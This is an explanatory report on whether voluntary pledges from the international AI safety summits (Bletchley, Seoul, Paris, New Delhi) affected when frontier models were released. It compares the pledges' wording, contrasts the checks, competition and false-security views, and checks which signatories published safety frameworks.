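# Whether international AI summit commitments changed when frontier models were released

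## What the summit pledges said about releasing models

Since 2023, governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) and invited the companies that build the most capable systems. The first was at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At or for these summits, leading AI companies made voluntary pledges about testing their models, setting limits on risk and reporting on safety. These summit pledges are not legally enforceable, and the companies that agreed to them are called signatories.

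Most of the pledges concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are, so the pledges now apply to their successors.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the summit pledges on when companies released their most capable models, so this section starts with the pledges' wording. A pledge is unlikely to have delayed a release unless it addressed release, for example by committing companies to wait for a test result. Seoul produced the fullest company pledge and New Delhi a narrower one. The Bletchley outcome was somewhere between a pledge and a shared statement of intent, and the documented role of Paris was mainly as a deadline.

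### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On the first day of the summit, countries adopted a general declaration on AI risk, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Companies were not parties to it. Their part came on 2 November, when leaders from ten countries and the European Union met Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI in a session on safety testing. China had joined the declaration the day before but is not listed for this session.

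Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister and the summit's host, described the outcome in the strongest terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" under which like-minded governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. He argued that, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety.

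*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's publication of the chair's statement on the session, records that participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and acknowledged the need to rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. The statement gives developers a responsibility to devise and carry out safety tests. It gives governments a role in seeing that external evaluations of models developed in their countries take place, under local law and "as appropriate". Most of the commitments to future work come from governments, which plan to invest in testing capacity, share results and work towards common standards. No company commits in the statement to hand over a model by a certain date, wait for a test result or hold back a model that performs badly.

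The difference between testing "before" release and testing "before and after" release affects release dates. If all outside testing must come before release, a slow test delays the launch. If testing should happen both before and after release, and nobody has set how much must come first, a company can allow a short test beforehand, leave the longer study for later, and still comply with the statement.

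Other documents from the summit fall between the two versions. The opening summary of the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is close to Sunak's speech, with countries and companies agreeing to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the narrower text further on, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and the United Kingdom welcomed commitments from companies to let its new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment. The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) refers to tests before and after deployment, and it quotes Sunak, on the same day as his speech, speaking of testing models "before and after they are released".

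Commentators at the time mostly took up the stronger one. City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported that the British government would test new models before release, and the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* listed an agreement for developers to submit their models to testing among the summit's concrete results. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), however, said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Sunak's remarks suggest it was voluntary. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he expected binding requirements to become necessary but thought it was time to move quickly without laws. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed the plan in the UK government's press release but warned that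 voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. In the same press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the new institute but did not mention the timing of model releases.

The companies' pledges at Bletchley are best read as promises to cooperate with testing before deployment, with the terms left open. The tester, the AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute and hereafter UK AISI), barely existed at the time. Its first milestone was to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024.

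The chair's list of "more ambitious policies" that participants left for future sessions included a much stronger idea, that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe. Developers would then have to take a model through "gates" before deploying it, perhaps once it had reached a certain level of capability. Adopting gates would have required release dates to depend on test results, but the chair recorded the proposal only as a topic for discussion. Several participants also wanted to put the voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing eventually.

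The Bletchley documents also use "released" and "deployed" interchangeably, but a study of dates needs to distinguish them. A model's release date is the day the general public or any paying customer can first use it. In a limited preview, a company gives access only to a group it has picked, such as a few research partners or security firms. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that built it, before or without release. A promise to test before deployment could apply at any of these points, and the earlier the point, the less the promise has to affect the release date.

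### Seoul, May 2024

The UK government first published the Seoul pledge, a numbered text with named company signatories, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. An archive copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The range is wider than at Bletchley, where the list for the testing session included no Asian company.

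These companies pledged to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which risks it tests for, what levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches them. The companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish. This is the only deadline in the Seoul text, and it applies to a document about models in general, so no individual model has a date.

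Eight paragraphs set out what the signatories will do. In paragraph I, they promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of evaluations by independent testers or governments, again as appropriate. The pledge therefore firmly commits signatories to an assessment before deployment but leaves outside evaluation largely to their discretion, so a company could satisfy the paragraph using only its own staff.

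In Paragraph II, signatories promise to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether a model has crossed a threshold or how close it is. They should take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and explain how they chose the thresholds, with specific examples. A company may define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Paragraph III adds a promise to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or stronger protection for unreleased weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

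Paragraph IV bears most directly on release. Signatories promise to set out explicit processes for a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. These include processes to develop and deploy it further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain with safeguards in place. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

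On its face, this is a promise to withhold a model, indefinitely if necessary, and the Bletchley statement contains nothing as strong. But its force depends on the signatory's own judgements. The company chooses the threshold, estimates the model's risk and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments and other outsiders may advise on the threshold and supply evidence about the risk, but none has a veto. The promise is also conditional. A company can release a model that never approaches a threshold on the planned date and still comply fully with paragraph IV. If a model crosses a threshold, the delay lasts as long as the safeguards take to build, and the text doesn't specify how long that may be.

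The pledge is also unclear because the signatories did not define "deploy". Paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment, so on a strict reading a company with a model over the threshold should stop working on it and stop using it internally. On a looser reading, the company may keep using the model internally while it prepares safeguards for the public version. The two readings could lead to the same release date but very different levels of risk before then.

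In the remaining paragraphs, signatories first promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and judge safeguards (paragraph V). In paragraph VI they promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, with internal governance, assigned responsibilities and sufficient resources. In paragraph VII they promise to be publicly transparent about all of this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. Because of the words "if at all", a company could comply by explaining that no outsider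 takes part.

Alongside the numbered paragraphs, the signatories affirmed their commitment to current best practices, two of which concern work before a launch. One is red-teaming, in which a company's own staff and outsiders deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The other is public reporting of a model's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses. The signatories set no timetable for either.

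The pledge states near the start that signatories' approaches to meeting it, as detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, "may evolve in the future" because the science is still evolving. A company that changes its approach must disclose the change and its reasons in public updates. There was good reason to allow this flexibility, because methods for measuring severe risks were immature in May 2024, and a company bound to its first attempt at a threshold might have found itself testing for the wrong thing a year later. But the clause also lets a signatory loosen a threshold as a model approaches it and still comply with the wording of the pledge, so long as it publishes an explanation. This flexibility extends to the promise not to deploy, which is in paragraph IV. On a stricter reading, only the approaches may change, and the outcomes they serve, above all the effective management of risk, stay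 fixed. The text gives that reading some support, but it is much harder to hold a company to "effectively" than to a named threshold.

### Paris, February 2025, and New Delhi, February 2026

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, nine months later. On 7 February 2025, shortly before that summit opened, the UK government recorded that additional organisations had agreed to the Seoul commitments. The official record of those commitments shows no new term about timing, and it has not been established whether companies made any new promise about release in Paris.

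In New Delhi, companies made new pledges about usage data and multilingual evaluation rather than about releasing models. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian government minister, announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments during the summit of 16 to 20 February 2026 and said that leading global and Indian companies had adopted them. The Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two commitments. The first is to publish statistics from anonymised and aggregated data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills. The second is to strengthen evaluations of how well AI systems work across languages and cultural contexts. Participating organisations can choose their own tools and benchmarks for these evaluations, and will work with local partners on languages that existing tests cover poorly.

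The evaluations in the second New Delhi pledge have a different purpose from those of Bletchley and Seoul. A Seoul evaluation is meant to find out whether a model poses a severe risk, and a bad result can count against deployment. The New Delhi evaluations concern whether a model serves, say, speakers of an under-represented language as well as it serves others. The announced terms attach no consequence to a poor score and contain nothing about thresholds or release. Usage statistics can only exist once people are using a model. A company could therefore keep both pledges without changing any launch date.

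### How a pledge could still shift a date

None of the texts found from the four summits requires a waiting period before release. No signatory promised in these texts to hold a finished model for a set number of days, give outside testers a minimum amount of time with it, or postpone a launch until a government responded. Any effect on release dates must have been indirect, through the work a pledge created or the conditions a company set for itself to keep the pledge.

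Measuring such an effect requires two dates besides the release date. The ready date is the day on which a company could have released a model if no further safety work had been required. The release gap is the number of days from the ready date to release. The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, in this case the date on which the company would have released the model had it never made the pledge. In symbols:

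Release gap = release date − ready date

Effect of the pledge = release date − counterfactual release date

This example uses an invented model because companies rarely publish the dates when their models are ready, and nobody can observe when a model would have come out without a pledge. Suppose a company deploys Model A internally on 2 March 2026, has it ready on 16 March, opens a limited preview to forty chosen customers on 30 March, and releases it on 27 April. The release gap, from readiness to release, is 42 days. If the company would have spent 28 of those days on its own safety tests even without the pledge, Model A would otherwise have come out on 13 April, so the pledge delayed it by 14 days. Attributing the whole release gap to the pledge would overstate its effect threefold.

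There are four routes by which those 14 days might have arisen.

The most obvious way a pledge could delay a release is by making the company wait for outside tests, which follows from the Bletchley agreement and, more loosely, from paragraph I of the Seoul text. The effect depends on when the testers begin. The testing window is the number of days outside evaluators had a model before its release. Suppose UK AISI has Model A for 14 days before release. If it starts only after the company has finished its own 28 days of tests, release slips from 13 to 27 April. If it works during those 28 days, the company can release on 13 April, without any delay from the pledge. The testing window and the company's cooperation are the same in both cases. A long testing window is therefore evidence of access, but only weak evidence of delay unless one also knows what else was happening at the time.

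A threshold that blocks release could have a far larger effect. Under paragraph IV, a company that finds Model A above its threshold must reduce the risk before it deploys the model. The work might take a week or a year, and if it fails the model stays unreleased. The company might also release a weaker version on the planned day and offer the full model only in a limited preview, so that the pledge changes what the public receives but not the launch date. These effects are hard to attribute to the summits because a cautious company could have adopted the same threshold without them. Seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published AI safety policies on 27 October 2023, days before Bletchley and seven months before Seoul.

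The third route is the report that accompanies a launch. Many developers publish a report on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, called a system card or model card. The Seoul signatories committed to public reporting of this kind, but not to having the report ready on release day. Reporting delays a model only if the company won't launch without the report and finishes it after everything else. A company that prefers to keep its launch date can publish the report late, leaving readers to wait for the evidence.

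The fourth way the pledges could have affected release dates is through the work of writing the safety framework. Between May 2024 and February 2025, signatories had to define thresholds, choose tests and assign responsibility for decisions, probably with some of the same specialists who prepare models for release. A launch planned for those months could have slipped because the staff were busy. This could have delayed any model due in that period, but the effect should have faded once the framework was published. The deadline might also have led to earlier releases, since a company with a nearly finished model had a reason to release it before its own new rules applied. Both effects are inferences from the deadline, and the Seoul text contains no evidence that either occurred.

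The routes would leave different public evidence. A company or an institute can publish the start and end dates of outside tests, and a company may announce that it is holding a model at a threshold. Staff time lost to drafting a framework would probably leave no public trace. A company may also wait for testers, build safeguards and write its report in the same fortnight, so adding up the time each took would exaggerate the delay.

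### The Dumfries House Principles, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity outside the summit series, published ten Dumfries House Principles, which it had developed in confidential talks with participants after King Charles III met AI leaders in Scotland that September (Constantin 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that tech companies agreed to the principles, but they appear to have helped draft the text without signing it. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the text only as developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal 2026), an article on a small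 news site, states that the text has no list of signatories. One principle calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm, according to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), but none of these accounts mentions a waiting period before release.

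## Three views of what the pledges did

People disagree about whether the pledges affected releases even indirectly. Some hold that the pledges added tests and rules that apply to a finished model before its public release (the checks view). Others think that release dates depend on competition, computing capacity and product readiness, and that the pledges record what companies would have done anyway (the competition view). Some critics worry that the pledges do harm by reassuring people more than the facts justify (the false-security view).

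The debate began slightly before the summits. In July 2023 seven American companies, all of which later signed the Seoul pledge, made similar promises to the White House. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, asked at the time whether those promises would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. Writers on the summit pledges have often borrowed arguments from that debate, and many of them think more than one answer is partly right.

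### The checks view

The British government was the first to make this case. At the close of the Bletchley summit, it presented its testing plan as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. Six months later, in its press release for the Seoul pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Sunak said the commitments set a precedent for global standards. Lee Jong Ho, South Korea's science minister, expected them to become best practice across the industry.

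Several researchers agreed in the same press release. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the pledge to help create shared standards faster and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was glad that companies would set out "red lines". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, came closest to a claim about release dates when he welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe.

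Put together, these arguments form a chain from a summit to a launch:

1. A summit gives governments a reason to found testing institutes, and companies agree to work with them.
2. The institutes examine models before release and look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.
3. Companies without a safety framework write one, including thresholds.
4. Inside each company, safeguards become a condition for launching, so a model that crosses a threshold waits until they are ready.
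5. Outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published rules, and a company that breaks them pays a price.
6. Legislators turn the practices that have worked into law, which then binds companies that never signed.

The best-documented link between the pledges and model releases is the creation of institutes that test models. UK AISI wrote in its fourth progress report that, following the Bletchley agreement, it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before deployment. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, who ran the institute, counted sixteen models that it had evaluated by its first anniversary. The institute also tests models that are already public, so that figure doesn't show how many it tested before release. Its methods include automated question sets, experts who probe a model through harmful scenarios, and trials that measure whether access to a model makes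 people better at potentially harmful tasks. Ilott and Leung wrote that the results give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven institutes founded after the British one, and attributes the demand for them to companies' own evaluations being inadequate for proper oversight. The same article describes UK AISI as the only well-resourced institute in the group, so much of this link depends on a single organisation.

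The spread of safety frameworks is further evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve that companies had published after Seoul. Companies that had no framework before they signed matter most to the checks view. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, listed new documents from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and took these as a sign that the industry treated its commitments seriously. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above its threshold as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. It also notes that some signatories had published no framework.

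Anthropic offers the clearest example of how a written rule could delay a launch. Anthropic (2026) called the policy it had adopted in September 2023 an "internal forcing function", meaning that it compelled staff to treat certain safeguards as requirements for launching and training new models. To meet its own standard against chemical and biological misuse, the company built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up that work. But it gives no figure for any delay to a model, and the policy predates the Bletchley summit, so the example is better evidence that written rules can delay launches than that the summit pledges did so.

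A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, who described having experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, argued that companies have reasons to keep a voluntary promise even if nobody can enforce it. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own employees. If it used the promise to advertise a product, it may face claims of deceptive advertising, and a listed company may face claims that it misled shareholders. Large organisations also find it much easier to create teams and procedures than to dismantle them.

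Wildeford adds that in negligence cases, courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for a certain risk before release, a developer that skips the test is in a weaker position if its model causes harm, even if it never made a pledge.

The last step in this argument is that pledges lead to legislation. Wildeford compares the process to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and regulators later based formal rules on them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the Seoul press release that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The commitments may also have influenced developers that did not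 sign them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024, though it does not establish that they were copying the Seoul commitments.

Most of these people claim that the pledges improved testing, rules or public scrutiny, and say nothing about release dates. The checks view could therefore be nearly all correct even if most launches happened on the planned day.

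### The competition view

People who doubt that the pledges changed anything often argue that governments needed companies to sign voluntarily, so they had to offer wording the companies would accept. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2023) that the vagueness of the White House promises could reflect what the companies were willing to agree to.

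According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul text also drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In the Seoul press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the pledge as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Signing required little new work from companies that already had such frameworks. If these companies later test their models more carefully than companies that never signed, the difference may be a selection effect, meaning that cautious companies were more likely to sign.

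If a pledge did require something new, competitive pressure would lead companies to break it. A company that delays a model alone bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone shares the reduction in risk, and it cannot be sure that rivals will wait. The Center for AI Safety argued after Seoul that companies could violate such policies without serious repercussions, and that profit motives can erode safety practices despite the best intentions. Wildeford, in the pessimistic half of his essay, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone took care.

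An invented example with two companies shows the structure. Each has a finished model and can either launch now or spend four weeks on further safety work. The numbers stand for the benefit to each company, in profit and public trust combined:

| | Company B waits | Company B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A waits** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| **Company A launches** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

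Company A and Company B each gain 2 by launching, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had waited. Suppose each has pledged to wait, and breaking the pledge lowers its payoff by *c*. Launching then yields 10 − *c* if the rival waits and 5 − *c* if the rival launches. If *c* is below 2, both still launch. If *c* is above 2, both wait, so the pledges delay both releases.

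Much of the disagreement between the checks view and the competition view is about the size of *c*. The Center for AI Safety puts it close to zero, whereas its reader's list of legal and reputational consequences implies that it can be substantial. A company may also be able to avoid most of these consequences by rewriting its promise before it applies, which the Seoul text allows if the company explains the change.

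*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches the sceptical result more formally, by modelling labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the danger of a catastrophe. A voluntary accord does not slow the race in this model, because it sets no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose how much it puts into research. If the contest for leadership is removed first, that closes more than ninety per cent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between labs that race and labs that coordinate. The labs in the model are simplified, and the paper does not use the finding to date any actual release.

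In February 2026 Anthropic, a signatory, used much the same reasoning to loosen its own rules. Its framework had implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the new version dropped this commitment. PC Gamer quotes the policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators.

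Seven outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

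Even an unchanged threshold may fail to stop a launch if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution, but Williams and Freund point out that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it would then have to pause or pay for expensive safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found the published frameworks too vague to make company decisions easy to predict.

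If rivals set the timetable, some launches should also happen earlier than planned. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2, planned for later that month, in response to Google's Gemini 3, after chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red". OpenAI disputed part of this when it released the model on 11 December. Its head of applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

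These arguments support two versions of the competition view. In the first, companies make only promises that could never restrain them. In the second, they make promises that could restrain them later, then withdraw them when that becomes likely. Models come out on the same day in both versions, but the recent retreats fit the second better, because a company has little reason to repeal a promise that could never have restrained it.

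### The false-security view

A pledge with no effect on releases would merely be useless if everyone knew it. The charge of false security requires three further things to be true, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **Belief.** People believe that a pledge lowers the risk from frontier models.
2. **Shortfall.** The pledge lowers the risk by less than they believe.
3. **Reliance.** Because of that belief, people take fewer other precautions, such as passing a law, paying for independent tests or checking a model before they use it.

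All three together amount to false security, but they don't yet show that the pledge did harm overall. That depends on whether the lost precautions were worth more than the pledge. If the pledge removes an amount of risk *r*, and the precautions that people drop would have removed an amount *p*, then:

Net change in risk = *p* − *r*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier models carry 100 units of risk. A pledge removes 5 units, but ministers believe it removes 30, so they shelve a law that would have removed 20. This leaves 95 units of risk instead of the 80 that would have remained if the law had passed without the pledge, so the pledge has raised the risk by 15. If the law would have removed only 3 units, the risk without the pledge would have been 97, and the pledge would have made the public slightly safer even though ministers overestimated its effect.

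*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes the most detailed argument for a shortfall. The British research institute published it four days before the Seoul summit, after speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations. The paper concludes that such tests have some value for exploring what a model can do but cannot determine whether products built on it are safe. A developer can train a model on the test questions or select tests that suit it. Small changes to a product after testing can alter its behaviour and override its safeguards, so a good result for an early version may have little bearing on the version released to the public. Safety also depends on where and how people use a system, which a laboratory test of the underlying model does not cover.

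The institute found the voluntary arrangement weak even where testers got access. Testers usually sent prompts to a model without seeing its training data, and some developers had not given UK AISI the access it asked for. The institute mainly objected that UK AISI could not block a release or attach conditions to one. The institute compared this to a system in which a drug company sets the standards for testing its own drug and no regulator can refuse approval.

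This criticism is mainly about what testing can achieve, and it doesn't measure what people think testing achieves. Andrew Strait, then an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, came closer to addressing the danger of relying on tests. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, he accepted that evaluations have a role but advised policymakers to be wary of basing decisions on them alone. UK AISI has issued its own warning. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

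Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public commitment can give the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it is changing nothing. They compared the public disclosures of sixteen companies with the White House promises and found evidence, on average, for 53 per cent of what they looked for. The researchers acknowledge that most of the promises did not require disclosure, so the low score doesn't prove that the companies did nothing. Their more basic finding is that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the promises, so the public could not easily learn whether companies had changed their conduct. They raise the illusion only as a possibility, and did not survey the public or officials to see how many people were under it.

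Some observers have taken a promise to be stronger than it was. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) described the Bletchley outcome as a joint commitment by governments and companies to safety-test advanced models before release, which goes further than the chair's statement. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, although a footnote in the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors were not matching them. They add that the company did not correct the impression. Both examples concern the wording of a promise. People who overestimate the wording will probably overestimate the protection too, but that is an inference.

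A reader who commented on Wildeford's essay stated the reliance view most plainly, arguing that people should not lull themselves into a false sense of safety about such a fast-moving technology, and that voluntary commitments might therefore be counter-productive as well as ineffective. Wildeford had warned of "safety washing", in which a company makes an ethical promise while the public is paying attention and quietly retreats later. One of his examples is Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the commitment in 2025.

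Other critics prefer law to pledges without claiming that pledges hinder law. Fortune (2024) quotes an open letter from a group of Bletchley summit participants calling for "enforceable regulatory mandates, not self-regulatory or voluntary measures". Someone could agree with them and still think a pledge is better than nothing. The false-security view requires the stronger claim that governments or others would have done more without the pledges.

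If that claim is right, a pledge could speed up some releases. Legislators satisfied with a pledge might decide against a law requiring a regulator to approve each frontier model, and later models would then come out sooner than they would have under the law. For example, a pledge could delay one model by two weeks but bring several others forward by months. No one has shown that this happened, but a comparison limited to the first launches after a summit could miss the larger effect.

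### How far the views can be true together

The competition view and the false-security view are compatible. If a pledge leaves a company's conduct unchanged, it removes no risk, and anyone who believes that it does is mistaken. To establish the false-security view, a critic who accepts the competition view therefore needs to show only that people believed the pledges reduced risk and relied on that belief. The competition view can also be true even if few people held that belief. If most officials were as doubtful about voluntary commitments as Richard Marles was at Bletchley, an ineffective pledge would mislead few of them.

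The pledges could both work as checks and create false security. For example, UK AISI might find a fault in a new model's safeguards, and the company might spend nine days repairing it before release. The test would have lowered the risk and delayed the release. A minister might then tell parliament that experts now test such models before the public can use them, and drop a bill that would have let the institute block a release. The minister would be relying too heavily on the test, even though it worked. A successful test may even be more reassuring than an empty promise, because officials can point to the fault it uncovered. Bengio guarded against this when he welcomed the Seoul pledge, adding that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

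The checks view and the competition view are harder to reconcile, but they may describe different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge may have changed little for them, while a company such as Amazon or xAI may have written its first one because it had signed. Both views can also be right about the same company, since a pledge can lead to an extra test without changing the release date set by competition. They directly conflict only when one side holds that a company waited to release a particular model because of its pledge and the other holds that it would have waited anyway.

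### What each view predicts

People who hold the three views rarely say what they would expect a record of launches to show. The predictions below follow from their arguments and treat each view as if it were the whole explanation. The false-security view is mainly about how people respond to the pledges, so several of its predictions are about what officials, journalists and customers do rather than what the companies do.

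| | Checks view | Competition view | False-security view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing windows** | More signatories give outside testers models before release after making a pledge, and the windows leave time to act on what testers find. | Windows fit into the company's existing timetable and shrink when a rival is about to launch. Any lead that signatories have over other companies existed before they signed. | Windows may be of any length. Officials and journalists cite the fact of testing without asking how long it lasted or what access testers had. |
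| **Release gaps** | Gaps grow after a pledge, mainly for models near a threshold. Other models show little change. | Gaps follow rivals' launches, computing capacity and product readiness, with no change that coincides with a pledge. | Any increase is smaller than people believe. Over several years gaps may be shorter than they would have been under the laws that the pledges displaced. |
| **Reasons given for delays** | Companies cite test results, missing safeguards or thresholds, and can point to the rule in their framework that required them to wait. | Companies cite quality, cost or capacity. They give safety reasons mostly when waiting costs them little, and revise a threshold that would cost them a lot. | Companies present ordinary delays as evidence of caution, and people accept this without independent confirmation. |
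| **Later legislation** | Laws take over the frameworks and tests, arrive sooner because companies have already tried them, and extend them to companies that did not sign. | Laws depend on politics and industry pressure. Where they resemble the pledges, they require what leading companies already do. | Legislators cite the pledges as a reason to postpone or weaken binding rules, and customers and funders also do less of their own checking. |

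## Whether companies published what they promised

The promises to publish are the easiest to check against these predictions, because a safety framework or a system card either exists or it doesn't. Such a check can establish compliance, meaning that a company did what it promised. It cannot establish an effect, meaning that the company acted differently than it would have without the promise, and either can occur without the other.

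Anthropic kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit, but the promise did not prompt its first framework. METR's *Published company policies* dates that framework to September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In its press release, the UK government asked for frameworks only from companies that "have not done so already".

Conversely, a pledge can have an effect even if the company breaks it. Suppose a company with no framework and no plan to write one promises to publish one by 10 February 2025, then publishes it on 14 March. The framework is 32 days late, but it would not exist without the pledge. Neither example requires a company to change a launch date.

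### Frameworks and the Paris deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, and four more joined later: the American developer Magic, the chipmaker Nvidia, and 01.AI and MiniMax of China. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, put the deadline for publishing at 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened.

The table below sorts all twenty signatories by when they published their frameworks. Its main sources are METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published documents, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies that have published one.

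| When the framework appeared | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Between Seoul and the Paris summit | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (as a draft) |
| By the end of March 2025, exact date not established | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |
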